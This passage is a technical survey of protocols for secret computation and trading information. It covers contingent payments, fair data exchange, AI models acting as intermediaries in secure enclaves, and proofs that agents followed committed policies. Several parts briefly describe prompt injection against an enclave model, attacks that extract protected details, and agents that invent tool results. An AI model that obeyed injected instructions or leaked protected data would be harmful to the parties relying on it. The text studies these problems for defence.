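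Garay and colleagues also found that earlier protocols for rational parties can fail when a real broadcast protocol replaces the perfect broadcast channel they assume, even if that protocol is secure in the ordinary sense. In Garay and colleagues' own framework, designers can make this replacement safely.

### Messages that let parties collude

An intermediary also keeps the parties from communicating directly. *Rational Secure Computation and Ideal Mechanism Design* (Izmalkov, Micali and Lepinski, 2005) shows that replacing the intermediary with a conversation between the parties can change the game. In its example, one player knows which of two equally likely situations holds, and the other doesn't. Each privately sends the intermediary a choice.

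| Situation | Choices that pay | Value to each player |
|---|---|---|
| First | Up and left | 2 |
| Second | Down and right | 1 |

All other combinations earn nothing. The second player does best by always choosing left, which earns 2 half the time, or 1 on average. If the first player can send the second a single bit, the two can choose correctly in both situations and earn 1.5 on average. This harms nobody else here, but two bidders in an auction could use a single bit to agree on who will bid low.

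Banning open discussion of bids doesn't stop bidders from communicating, because cryptographic protocols need random choices and a party can hide a message in them. For example, a bidder can try different random strings until the last bit of its commitment is the bit it wants to send. This takes two attempts on average, and the commitment looks like any other. A zero-knowledge proof that the commitment is valid doesn't reveal the signal, and the proof's own random choices can hide further messages.

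Izmalkov and colleagues close the channel by leaving each party only one permitted action at every step after it has chosen its input. Anything else counts as quitting and leads to a large fine. The players sit around a table with identical envelopes and a ballot box, which supplies much of the randomness by shuffling the envelopes. For instance, a player can put three identical sets of the numbers 1 to 5 into five larger envelopes, with one number from each set in each envelope, and shuffle them. Everyone then knows that the three sets are in the same random order, but nobody knows the order. At the end, the players swap envelopes simultaneously to learn the result. Izmalkov and colleagues show that players can compute any function this way without creating new opportunities to collude.

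Software agents can't run protocols that require passing physical envelopes, and Garay and colleagues note that standard cryptography can't provide the communication channels these protocols assume. For the narrower task of reconstructing a shared secret, Fuchsbauer and colleagues claim to remove hidden channels without physical devices.

### What the designer has to know

The designer of a protocol for rational parties has to know roughly what the parties want. In the pricing example, b = 0.4 works if learning the price alone is worth 3. If learning it alone is worth 5, withholding is worth 5 × 0.4 + 0.6 = 2.6, and a rational party withholds in the first round. Halpern and Teague reply that the designer needs only a bound, because any smaller b works too. But a cautious bound makes the exchange slower, and the parties may have good reason to hide how much they value the secret.

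That value often depends on outside uses of the result that only the party knows about. Some parties may care more about keeping the result from a rival than about learning it, and no choice of b makes those parties cooperate. In the example, a deposit worth more than 1 would make a party send its share even if every round is real, but choosing the deposit's size requires the same uncertain estimate.

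The recommended behaviour may also be only one of several equilibria. If the seller never sends its share, the buyer gains nothing by sending its own, so mutual silence is an equilibrium too. Gordon and Katz observe that when every participant's share is needed, no party prefers another equilibrium to the recommended one. Agents that run the same standard software would therefore probably cooperate, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

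Researchers are still working on the theory. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025) revisits Halpern and Teague's game so that game theorists can analyse a protocol without working through its cryptography. Designers of specific applications can keep the older assumption. *Truth, Justice, and Secrecy* (2025) uses secret sharing to divide a resource among parties with private preferences, and relies on an honest majority that won't pool its shares to uncover those preferences.

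## How can information be sold before the buyer sees it?

An agent that sells information can't let the buyer inspect it before paying. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described the problem as a fundamental paradox. The buyer doesn't know what the information is worth until it has it, but by then "he has in effect acquired it without cost".

Arrow expected buyers to judge information by what similar information had been worth in the past. Suppose half of all market reports are worth 70 to the buyer and the rest are worth nothing. The buyer will then pay at most 35 for a report it hasn't read. A seller who wants at least 50 for a good report won't sell, so the buyer and seller miss a trade worth 20 between them. Arrow noted that property rights in the use of information would solve the problem, but he thought the law could only partly protect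 something so intangible.

The paradox combines two problems. The buyer wants to know that the information is what it needs, and neither side wants to move first. A zero-knowledge proof solves the first problem if a program can check the information. To solve the second, the buyer can offer a payment that the seller can collect only by revealing a key.

### Buying a key instead of a solution

Gregory Maxwell combined the two in 2011 in a protocol called zero-knowledge contingent payment. Suppose a buyer and a seller have agreed on a price of 60 for the solution to a puzzle.

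1. The buyer writes a program that checks solutions. It doesn't need to know how to find one.
2. The seller picks a random key k, encrypts the solution with it, and computes y, the hash of k.
3. The seller sends the buyer the encrypted solution and y, with a zero-knowledge proof of two facts. The ciphertext contains a solution that the program accepts, and y is the hash of the key that decrypts it.
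4. The buyer checks the proof and locks 60 in a Bitcoin transaction. The seller can collect the money with its signature and a value whose hash is y. If it hasn't done so after 100 blocks, or about 17 hours, the buyer can take the money back.
5. The seller collects the 60, which puts k on the blockchain. The buyer reads k there and decrypts the solution.

Everyone can see k, but only the buyer has the ciphertext. The signature prevents anyone else who sees k from taking the money.

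A fair exchange needs a third party, and Campanelli, Gennaro and colleagues point out in *Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payments Revisited* (2017) that the blockchain plays this role here. It holds the money, checks one hash and enforces a deadline. The transaction that pays the seller also gives the buyer the key, and nothing on the blockchain reveals what is for sale.

The buyer could also put the checking program on a blockchain and offer 60 to anyone who submits a solution. Bitcoin's scripting language is too limited for this. Ethereum's can handle it, but *WI is Not Enough* (Fuchsbauer, 2019) points out that a complex check would be expensive and that the solution would become public.

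### The first sale

In 2011 there was no practical way to prove statements about arbitrary programs. SNARKs later provided one, and in February 2016 Maxwell paid 0.10 bitcoin for the solution to a 16-by-16 Sudoku from Sean Bowe, a member of the Zcash cryptocurrency team. The sale took place live at a conference in Barbados, with Maxwell joining from California. According to Bitcoin Core's *zero knowledge contingent payments announcement* (2016), a laptop took about 20 seconds to make the proof and a few milliseconds to check it.

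Maxwell suggests a more useful sale, in which owners of e-book readers could jointly buy the master keys from a failing manufacturer, so they could load their own books after the company's servers shut down. He expects such protocols to be most valuable for frequent tiny payments, where a legal dispute would cost more than the goods, and for very large sales, where courts are too slow, unreliable or public.

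### A buyer that rigs the setup

The SNARK in this sale needed a secret setup. Maxwell and Bowe let the buyer run it, since the proof only has to convince the buyer. This stops the seller from forging a proof, but Campanelli and colleagues showed that it lets the buyer cheat. The seller uses numbers from the setup to make its proof, and a buyer that chooses malformed numbers can make the proof leak part of the solution.

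Campanelli and colleagues tested this against Bowe's software. Their dishonest buyer had at least a 1/9 chance of learning the exact value of one Sudoku cell without paying, and the seller's software didn't detect the cheating. A blind guess in an ordinary nine-digit puzzle also has a 1/9 chance of being right, but this buyer knows when it has the right value.

Researchers have proposed several repairs. The seller can check every number in the setup, which takes at least 800,000 checks of 4.5 milliseconds each. Or the two sides can generate the setup in a joint computation and reuse it for later sales. Bowe recommended this second option in Electric Coin Company's *Pay-to-sudoku Revisited*, and Zcash had already created its own setup that way.

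A faster repair used a few minimal checks and a witness-indistinguishable proof, a weaker kind of proof in which the verifier can't tell which of several possible witnesses the prover used. This doesn't protect the solution to a Sudoku that has only one, so Campanelli and colleagues also changed the statement being proved. The seller proves that it can collect the money only if the ciphertext contains a valid solution, and the buyer doesn't find out beforehand whether it does.

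Fuchsbauer showed that this repair fails. The buyer can alter one number in the setup so that the proof is valid only if a particular bit of the seller's secret is 0. Bowe had also advised sellers to verify their own proofs before sending them, but a seller that withholds an invalid proof reveals that the bit is 1.

| Who does the setup | Time, according to Fuchsbauer | Secure against a dishonest buyer? |
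|---|---|---|
| Buyer, without checks (original) | 1 minute | No |
| Buyer, with minimal checks and the new statement | 2 minutes | No |
| Buyer, with the seller checking every number | More than 1 hour | Yes |
| Both, in a joint computation | More than 3 hours, but reusable | Yes |

Proof systems without a secret setup, such as Bulletproofs and STARKs, avoid this problem because the buyer has nothing to rig.

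### When the proof is the product

Suppose a customer offers to pay a storage company for evidence that it still has the customer's files. In a contingent payment, the company would first have to prove that it holds valid evidence. But that proof would already show the customer that the company has the files, so the customer could leave without paying. An exchange that charges for a proof of solvency has the same problem. So does a researcher who sells a software bug, if knowing that a bug exists would be enough to make the software company delay a release.

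In Campanelli and colleagues' protocol for services, the buyer learns that the seller's evidence is valid only when the seller collects payment. The seller first publishes a string y and proves that either it has valid evidence and y is the SHA-256 hash of a value it knows, or it has no valid evidence and y comes from a different hash function. The buyer can't tell which is true. It then offers to pay for a value whose SHA-256 hash is y. A seller without valid evidence can't collect, because nobody can feasibly find inputs for which the two functions give the same result.

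Fuchsbauer refuted Campanelli and colleagues' belief that witness indistinguishability was enough here too, showing that some witness-indistinguishable proofs would reveal whether the seller has the evidence. The proof has to be fully zero-knowledge even when the buyer rigs the setup. In *Recurring Contingent Service Payment*, Abadi, Murdoch and Zacharias found that the 2017 service protocols also waste the seller's resources and leak information in real time.

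### Paying first and complaining later

Proving validity in advance is slow for large files, and an honest seller has to do it for every sale. *FairSwap* (Dziembowski et al., 2018) instead lets the buyer complain afterwards. A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out, resolves the complaint.

The seller encrypts the file and every intermediate result of the validity check, and sends them to the buyer. The seller also gives the contract a commitment to the key and the root of a Merkle tree over the encrypted data. The buyer pays the price into the contract, and the seller reveals the key. The buyer then decrypts everything and repeats the check. If the file is invalid, at least one step must be wrong, and the buyer sends that step to the contract. The contract recomputes it and refunds the money. If the buyer doesn't complain before the deadline,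 the seller collects the payment.

For example, the buyer may want a file with a known hash, computed by splitting the file into blocks and hashing them in pairs. To complain, the buyer submits the two inputs and the false output of a single hash, with Merkle paths showing that the seller sent them. For a file with a million small blocks, the complaint is about 3 KB. An exchange cost about $1.73 in fees at the exchange rate Dziembowski and colleagues assumed, whereas storing one megabyte on Ethereum would have cost over $500.

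The buyer has to stay online to complain in time. A complaint also makes part of the file public, and Avizheh, Haffey and Safavi-Naini (2022) point out in *Privacy-preserving FairSwap* that both sides can exploit this. A dishonest buyer can demand a discount by threatening a false complaint that would expose sensitive parts of the file. A dishonest seller can deliver a worthless file with the buyer's name in it, so that complaining would reveal who tried to buy what. Avizheh and colleagues prevent this by splitting the values in the check into random pieces, so that the few pieces in a complaint reveal nothing. *OptiSwap* (Eckey, Faust and Schlosser, 2019) reduces the extra data to almost nothing when both sides are honest, and protects each side against an opponent who tries to run up its fees.

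### Large files and models

In Fair Data Exchange, a protocol from 2024, the seller again gives a proof in advance, this time that the ciphertext contains the file behind a public commitment, so the buyer doesn't have to watch for a deadline. *Fair Data Exchange at Near-Plaintext Efficiency* (Khabbazian, 2025) reports that this takes over 40 seconds for a 128 KiB file, which would mean about 11 hours for 128 MiB.

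Khabbazian's version applies the slow encryption and proof only to a random sample of the file. The seller first adds redundancy with an error-correcting code so that a sample is enough. If the code doubles the file's length, for instance, the buyer can recover the file even if a quarter of the symbols are wrong. A seller who wants to ruin the file must corrupt more than a quarter of them, and the chance that 300 random checks would all miss the errors is less than 1 in 10³⁷. The number of checks doesn't grow with the file, so Khabbazian considers the method practical for gigabytes of data, including the weights of AI models. Settling the payment through Lightning, a faster network built on Bitcoin, would cut the fee from about $10 on Ethereum to less than a cent.

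A commitment guarantees which model the buyer gets but not how good the model is. In a protocol by Kang and colleagues, which *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) reviews, the provider commits to its model and the buyer commits to a set of test questions. The buyer then reveals the questions, and the provider proves that the model reaches the promised accuracy. A provider that fails to prove this loses a deposit. Because the provider commits before it sees the questions, it can't train the model on them.

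This gives no formal guarantee for other data. If the model gets 90% of 1,000 questions right and the buyer's later questions are of the same kind, its accuracy on them should be within about 2 percentage points of 90%. If the later questions are different, the test may be of little use in predicting its accuracy.

### Documents for AI agents

AI agents often look up documents before they answer a question, and some of the best sources charge for access. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (Yao, Barahimi and Ravi, 2026) describes how an agent can compare documents from several providers before it buys one, using homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. The agent and each provider create keys that decrypt only when used together. Each provider encrypts its best document for the agent's query, and the agent computes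 a relevance score and a hash of the document without decrypting it. They then decrypt only the score and hash. The provider sees these results first and can stop if they would reveal too much. The agent buys the highest-scoring document with a contingent payment, and the provider proves that the key it is selling will decrypt a document with the same hash.

The score solves only part of the quality problem, because it measures how well a document fits the query. An invented document on the right subject could score higher than an accurate one.

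Two other designs are for datasets. In *PrivaDE* (2025), a model's owner and a dataset's owner use MPC to score the dataset before the sale, and payment then releases the key. The largest model in its tests had 4.5 million parameters, far fewer than current language models have. *PriME-Deal* (2026) settles sales with a complaint period, as FairSwap and OptiSwap do. All three are research designs.

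None of these protocols limits what a buyer does with the information afterwards. Arrow observed that a single buyer can destroy the seller's monopoly by copying the information at almost no cost. If a seller hopes to sell a dataset to 100 customers at 60 each, the first customer may resell it for 10. The seller still needs a contract or copyright to prevent this.

### Ideas that no program can judge

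Contingent payment works for a Sudoku solution, a decryption key or a file with a known hash because a program can check whether each is valid. Nobody can write such a program for a business idea. The seller can prove that a ciphertext contains 500 words of English, but not that the words describe a profitable plan or one that is new to the buyer.

The buyer of a large collection of data can judge a sample instead. In Paypub, which Peter Todd proposed in 2014, the buyer sees a random part of the data, and the seller has to unlock the rest to collect the payment. People can then evaluate material that no program can check, but some cheating will go unnoticed. If 5% of 1,000 records are false, a sample of 50 contains no false ones about 7% of the time. A business idea can't be sampled this way, because a part large enough to judge may give away the whole.

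An expert could read the idea and sign a rating, and the seller could prove in zero knowledge that the encrypted text has a rating of at least 8 out of 10. The buyer then has to trust the expert's judgement, and the seller has to trust the expert not to use the idea. An AI agent that inspects the idea inside a secure enclave could take the expert's place, as long as it reveals nothing if the buyer declines to buy.

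## Can an AI model in a secure enclave replace the protocol?

An AI model in a secure enclave can answer questions that no practical protocol can handle, and it takes seconds. But the parties give up the mathematical guarantee that the answer is right and that their secrets stay hidden.

Suppose two research groups want to know whether their unpublished projects overlap, but neither wants to show its list first. Private set intersection wouldn't help, because the groups would describe the same project in different words. Nobody can write a circuit that recognises "the same research question". A language model can judge whether two descriptions match, but running one under MPC takes minutes per token. Inside an enclave, the model can read both lists as plain text while the hardware hides them from the machine's owner.

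### A model as the intermediary

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a model in place of the trusted intermediary. The model must keep nothing between sessions, and data must enter and leave only in ways that the parties have agreed on and can verify. The model must also be good enough at the task for the parties to accept its answers.

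The two research groups would proceed roughly as follows.

1. They agree on a model and a prompt, on lists of project descriptions as the input, and on a single yes or no as the output.
2. Each group checks an attestation that the enclave runs this setup, then sends its list in encrypted form.
3. The enclave decrypts the lists, and models acting for the two groups discuss them until they agree on an answer or give up.
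4. A second enclave checks that the output is only a yes or a no, and releases it.
5. The first enclave erases the session.

Shumailov and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for a regulator checking whether a company stores customer data safely, and for a landlord checking whether a tenant has damaged the property.

The groups have to trust the chip maker, the software that controls inputs and outputs, and the model's judgement, whereas MPC relies on a mathematical assumption or an honest majority. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting guarantees are weaker. They consider this partly unavoidable, because a question in everyday language doesn't define a precise function, so nobody can prove that an answer is correct.

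If each session is erased, the model can't detect repeated probing with invented projects, so the software around it has to limit the number of sessions.

### When the model is wrong or swayed

Shumailov and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on graph three-colouring, the problem used in the first zero-knowledge proofs for all of NP. They gave it a thousand random graphs with 5 to 25 points and asked whether a given colouring of each was correct. It was right only 35% of the time. It accepted 14% of the correct colourings, and 83% of the colourings it accepted were correct. These figures imply that about 73% of the colourings were correct, so a program that accepted every colouring would have been right about twice as often.

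Gemini 1.5 Flash is a small model from 2024, and newer models should do better. But this model wrote correct code for checking a colouring more often than it correctly checked one itself. When a question has a precise answer, the model should therefore write a program, which the parties then run in an enclave or under MPC.

A party can also try to change the model's answer by prompt injection, for example with a project description that tells it to output "no". Restricting the output to one bit limits how much the model can reveal, but a hidden instruction could still change what that bit means. It could make the model output "yes" only if the other group is studying a particular protein.

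The parties can filter inputs and train the model to resist malicious instructions, but they can't rule out that some text will still manipulate the model. Full attestation makes defense harder because it requires a model with public weights, so attackers can search for effective texts on their own copy.

### A working system

Duddu and He (2026) built and tested a system of this kind in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. It answers questions about a private document or database and finds the categories that several private lists share. For example, if one doctor prescribes warfarin and aspirin and two others prescribe different drugs of the same types, it can report, without naming any drug, that all three prescribe anticoagulants and anti-inflammatory painkillers.

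An enclave doesn't stop a model from putting secrets in its answer, so Duddu and He added two defences. They trained the model to withhold protected details even under attack, and a second model checks every answer and rewrites any that still discloses them. The system also pads answers to a fixed length, so response time doesn't reveal their original length.

The experiments used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on one H100 GPU, and the table gives the range across them. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when an answer leaves out correct content or adds wrong content. The last two columns show how often the models disclosed a protected detail in response to questions designed to extract it.

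| Task | F1 without defences | F1 with defences | Leaks without defences | Leaks with defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | 0.64–0.81 | 0.62–0.80 | 59–100% | 1–3% |
| Categories shared by several lists | 0.68–0.78 | 0.64–0.69 | 49–100% | 2–4% |
| Questions to a database | 0.64–0.69 | 0.62–0.67 | 80–100% | 0–3% |

The defences work well, but a leak rate of 3% is very high by cryptographic standards. If leaks are independent, a party that asks 30 such questions has a 60% chance of learning at least one protected detail.

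The true rate is probably higher. Duddu and He point out that they counted only details that an automatic tool had marked as sensitive beforehand. The judge that looked for paraphrased secrets was a copy of Qwen3-8B, the model that had checked the answers, so it would tend to miss the same leaks.

An answer about a document takes 2 to 3 seconds, the check adds 8.6 seconds, and a rewrite adds 29.4 seconds. Running a model in an enclave slows it by less than 7%, according to benchmarks that Duddu and He cite. The database task is slower because the model reads every record for every question, so that nobody can tell from the access pattern which records mattered. At about 2 seconds per record, a pass over 100,000 records would take more than two days, although several parties can share it.

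For each answer, the enclave signs hashes of the model's weights, the inputs, the prompt, the output and the result of the check, along with a fresh random number from the verifier. The verifier recomputes the hashes of whatever it knows, such as its own question and the answer it received, and compares the others with commitments that the data owners have published. Hashing the weights takes about a minute at the start, and the rest adds less than 0.2% to the running time.

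The verifier can then be confident that the agreed model produced this answer from these inputs, as long as the hardware is sound. The attestation does not show whether the answer is right, because a model that wrongly reports no overlap between two projects produces the same kind of evidence as one that reports correctly.

### Selling an idea that no program can judge

Arrow's paradox also applies to an inventor who needs an investor's backing, and economists call the result a hold-up problem. Suppose an invention is worth 100 with that backing and 20 if the inventor develops it alone. The inventor expects the investor to take the idea without paying, so he keeps it secret and earns 20, while the investor earns nothing.

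*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes an arrangement that works like a non-disclosure agreement enforced by hardware. An inventor and an investor each send an AI agent into an enclave. The inventor's agent reveals the idea, and the two agents bargain over a price. If both accept, the enclave releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor at the same time. If either declines, the enclave deletes everything.

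They argue that zero-knowledge proofs about selected properties wouldn't be enough. A buyer who sees proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds may expect a forklift and receive an elephant. Just knowing that a solution exists can also be valuable, as with the sale of a software bug.

Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split the gain from a deal equally. The gain in the example is 80, so the inventor receives 20 + 40 = 60 and the investor keeps 40. In general, if the inventor alone could realise a share α of the invention's value, the inventor's share of the value in a deal is

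θ = (1 + α)/2.

They prove that with faultless agents and a secure enclave, the only equilibrium is full disclosure and a deal at this price. Both sides do better than they would without the enclave.

This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem that no rule captures every worthwhile deal, because both agents know what the idea is worth once it has been revealed inside the enclave. But the economic model also assumes that both know what the inventor could earn alone. If only the inventor knew this, they would have a reason to lie, because claiming 40 instead of 20 would get them 70 instead of 60.

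The arrangement relies on the investor's agent forgetting the idea if there is no deal, which a human investor can't promise to do. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, study other uses of such a promise. For example, an auctioneer that provably forgets the losing bids can't use them to set the next minimum price. The promise is only as reliable as the enclave, because it is worthless if a hidden copy of the information exists.

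### How valuable a secret can an enclave protect?

A provider that runs enclaves might steal an idea if it is valuable enough. To make this harder, Stephenson and colleagues divide the secret among enclaves from five providers, so that at least three would have to collude to recover it. If the idea is worth V, the chance of detection is p, and each provider loses C if caught, collusion doesn't pay as long as

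(1 − p) × V/3 ≤ p × C.

If p is about 4.4% and C is $7.5 billion, the estimated value of a provider's entire enclave business, the limit is about $1 billion. An inventor with a more valuable idea would reveal only a part worth up to that limit, which is still better for both sides than revealing nothing.

Stephenson and colleagues call their assumptions somewhat ad hoc, and the limit depends heavily on them. They assume that a breach at a single provider has a 0.5% chance of being detected, and that a conspiracy of three providers is much easier to detect than three separate breaches. If the conspiracy were no easier to detect, the limit would fall to about $340 million. The calculation doesn't cover outside hackers, who have no enclave business to lose.

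Dividing the secret also has a practical problem, because it protects the idea only in storage and the agents have to read the idea to discuss it. One enclave could put the pieces together, but then a breach of that enclave would expose the idea. The enclaves could instead run the agents jointly under MPC, but that is far too slow for a conversation.

### Agents that pay the wrong price

The investor's agent may misjudge the price. Suppose inventions are worth anything from 0 to 100, the inventor's share is 60%, and the agent's offer misses the right price by a random amount of up to E in either direction. The inventor's agent rejects every offer below the right price, so the investor closes deals only at the right price or above.

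Without a budget, the investor loses money on average once E exceeds 40. If the investor caps its budget at 60, the right price for the best possible invention, it can tolerate errors of up to 60. The enclave's ordinary code should enforce the cap and the inventor's acceptance threshold, so that neither agent can persuade the other to violate them.

Stephenson and colleagues conclude that the arrangement preserves most of its benefits even with seriously flawed agents. This seems too optimistic, because half of all offers are too low and get rejected, however small the errors are. In the example, the inventor's agent would turn down 59 and leave the inventor with 20. A lower acceptance threshold would save many of these deals, but an investor who knew the threshold was lower would have a reason to offer less.

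### Do agents recognise a secure environment?

According to the theory, the inventor's agent discloses everything in a secure enclave and nothing elsewhere. Language models don't behave this way, as Bottazzi and Park (2026) report in *Security awareness in LLM agents*. In an earlier experiment, they had models play the board game Diplomacy, and the models formed fewer and weaker alliances when their negotiations were protected. They suspected that the models didn't adjust to the protection.

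In a test of this, ten models acted as an inventor's agent and replied to a buyer who wanted the technical details. The prompt described the conversation as either unprotected or inside an enclave. In two of the four settings, the model also had to call a tool that reported whether the enclave's attestation was valid. Each model handled each of ten inventions five times per setting, for 2,000 runs in all. Another model scored each reply from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed).

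| Model | Told it is unprotected | Told it is in an enclave | Enclave, attestation passes | Enclave, attestation fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
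| Grok 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| **All models** | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less when the attestation failed. When it passed, seven disclosed more than when they had only the prompt's assurance, and three disclosed less. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash disclosed nothing in at least half of their replies after a passing attestation, which may reflect trouble with the tool rather than distrust. GPT-5.2 disclosed more than half of the details even when told that the conversation could leak.

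The low scores may have causes other than distrust of the enclave. The prompt included an instruction to weigh progress towards a deal against the risk of leaks, and a note that real enclaves aren't perfectly secure. The test also covered only the first reply, and a careful negotiator might disclose the rest later.

The tool returned a prepared report, and no real enclave was involved. Bottazzi and Park don't think this undermines their results, because a model can only judge by the text it receives. But for the same reason, a dishonest host could fool an agent with a false report. The inventor should therefore have ordinary software, rather than the model, check the report. The software can verify the chip maker's signature before it hands over the idea, and the inventor can then instruct the agent to disclose everything.

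### Trusting the hardware

Anyone who holds the chip maker's signing keys could attest to an enclave that doesn't exist. Using chips from several makers can reduce this risk but not remove it. Enclaves can also leak information through timing, power use or patterns of memory access. Duddu and He leave most of these leaks out of scope.

According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and SecurityWeek, researchers have broken enclave protections by gaining physical access to the machine, and Intel and AMD do not design their products to withstand such attacks. Neither the buyer nor the seller should therefore host the enclave. A neutral host is safer, but the two sides have to find one they both trust.

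Agents can limit what a broken enclave exposes by giving the model only the information its task requires. For instance, a model in an enclave could judge whether an invention suits the investor, while a garbled circuit compares the two sides' price limits. Breaking the enclave would then expose the invention but not the price limits.

| | MPC | Zero-knowledge proof | Model in an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
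| Task | A precise function of several parties' secrets | A precise claim, usually about one party's secrets | A question in ordinary language about anyone's secrets |
| Speed | 0.2 seconds to compare two prices between continents; 5 to 14 minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model | Milliseconds for a range; minutes or more for a large language model | 2 to 3 seconds per answer for a model with 7 to 9 billion parameters; 10 to 40 seconds with leak checks |
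| Assumption | A hard mathematical problem, an honest majority, or both | A hard mathematical problem and, for some systems, an honest setup | An honest chip maker, a secure machine and a capable model that resists manipulation |
| Kind of error | Correct result from false inputs; a party may quit early | Valid proof about false data | Plausible but wrong answer; occasional leak that nobody notices |

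## Can an agent prove that it followed its policy, and does that prove its intent?

An agent can prove that a rule or model it fixed in advance produced a particular decision from particular inputs. This doesn't prove its intent, because different aims can lead to the same decision.

Suppose a buyer's purchasing agent declines a seller's offer of 72, and the seller suspects that the agent had already promised the order to a friend. The agent can answer this suspicion if it has a committed policy, which is a decision rule or model fixed by a commitment before the decisions it is to govern. It proves the following statement:

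There are weights W and a random string r such that C = Com(W; r) and M(W, x, s) = y.

C is the public commitment, M is the declared model, x is the input, s is the random seed and y is the decision. W contains the numbers that determine how the model behaves. For a simple rule, W may be little more than a price limit of 70. W and r stay secret. The exchange takes five steps.

1. The agent publishes C before it talks to any seller.
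2. The seller sends its offer of 72, with delivery in 20 days.
3. If the policy makes random choices, the two sides draw a seed together.
4. The agent runs the policy on the offer and gets "decline".
5. The agent sends this decision with the proof. The seller checks the proof against C, the seed and its own copy of the offer.

The seller now knows that the agent didn't change its policy after seeing the offer. If the decision also depends on private notes, the agent has to commit to those notes beforehand and prove that it used them.

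If the statement being proved leaves out the rule for when a reply ends, an agent whose model writes "I accept, if you deliver within 10 days" could send only "I accept" and still pass verification. Solberg therefore includes this stopping rule in the statement that Sable proves, and points out that FlashProve still accepts a reply cut short as a shorter reply. Sable's verifier also needs the whole input, including any instructions that the operator placed before the visible text.

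### A short rule and a language model

An agent can prove in milliseconds that it followed the policy "accept if the price is at most 70 and delivery takes at most 30 days", and anyone allowed to read that rule can work out what the agent will do with the next offer. If the policy is a large language model, the proof takes minutes, and nobody can tell how the model will treat the next offer by reading its billions of weights. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that developers can formally verify a rule-based bot against its specification, but that current proof systems can't do this for a model with 13 billion parameters. A language model's decisions also depend on its instructions, tools and sampling settings, so the commitment has to cover those as well as the weights.

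Often the agent can leave the model out of the proof and prove only that the resulting order costs at most 70 and goes to an approved supplier. Gopalakrishna's gateway for order limits works this way. Gopalakrishna credits an earlier system, Aegis, with first proposing proofs of policy compliance over an agent's private data. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) describes a general form in which one proof ties together the agent, the exact request, the circumstances and the policy. It presents this as a hypothesis, supported so far by a prototype for short explicit rules.

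A proof that the agent stayed within its spending limits protects the buyer from overspending, but it doesn't address the seller's suspicion that the agent declined a good offer in order to help a friend, since declining an offer breaks no spending limit. To rule this out, the agent has to prove that its policy produced the refusal.

### From one decision to a whole session

A purchasing agent usually takes many steps, such as looking up prices, sending text to a model on someone else's server and calling a payment service. Whoever runs the agent's software could change any of these messages. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers have already impersonated their own agents for financial gain. It proposes a public document that names the agent's model and tools and specifies how to check each one. Every step comes with its own proof, and the verifier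 checks that the steps fit together.

Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent on this principle. It gets market data through a proxy in a secure enclave and its decisions from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. A notary helps run the encrypted connection to the model, much as the seller does in DECO, and signs a commitment to the conversation. An authenticated decision took 5.8 seconds on average. In wider tests, notarisation made the first message take 15% to 80% longer. By the 32nd message, a reply took about two to eight times as long as without notarisation, because the agent resends the growing conversation each time.

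These proofs show that a particular server sent a particular reply, but not that the server ran the model it named, because Grigor and colleagues assume that outside services are honest.

In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove the execution of the agent's own program. Each turn's proof also verifies the proof from the turn before, so nobody can remove or reorder turns. On a computer with an Apple M1 chip, their prototype took less than 20 milliseconds per turn to run the program and 38 to 40 seconds to generate the proof. Checking the proof after three turns took 93 milliseconds. The design also requires a proof that each reply from the remote model came over a genuine web connection, but the published timings don't list this step separately.

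*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes a check that takes less computation. Someone runs the model again on the recorded input, and the agent proves in zero knowledge that the new output sufficiently resembles the original. The proof takes 174 to 750 milliseconds, depending on the length of the output. But the proof shows only that the agent has two similar texts. If the agent repeats the run itself, it could submit the same invented text twice, so the verifier needs someone it trusts to do it.

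### Are signed records enough?

Basu (2026) argues in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that interactive agents don't need proofs of the model's computation, because such proofs take too long and need expensive hardware, and because a correctly computed answer can still be false. In Basu's system, the software around the model calls each tool and signs a receipt with a key that the model has no access to. If the model reports five search results but the receipt records three, a checker flags the difference.

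The check added less than 15 milliseconds per response. In a test with 1,800 simulated responses, 1,200 of which contained planted errors, it caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. Basu designed both the system and the test, so real errors may be harder to catch.

Basu is right that receipts are enough for someone who wants to check their own agent. They are weaker evidence between strangers because Basu's signatures use the same secret key for signing and checking, so a buyer who holds the key could forge receipts to show the seller. In the published format, the signature covers a hash of the tool's output but not the separate count and facts that the checker compares with the model's claims. A careful verifier would have to recompute those from the output.

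Public-key signatures from the tools would solve the forgery problem. A bank could sign a record that the buyer paid 62, and the seller could check it without being able to forge one. Signed records are therefore enough to establish what happened if both sides trust the signer. They can't show that a secret policy produced a refusal unless the signer saw the policy and ran it.

### What the agent can still do

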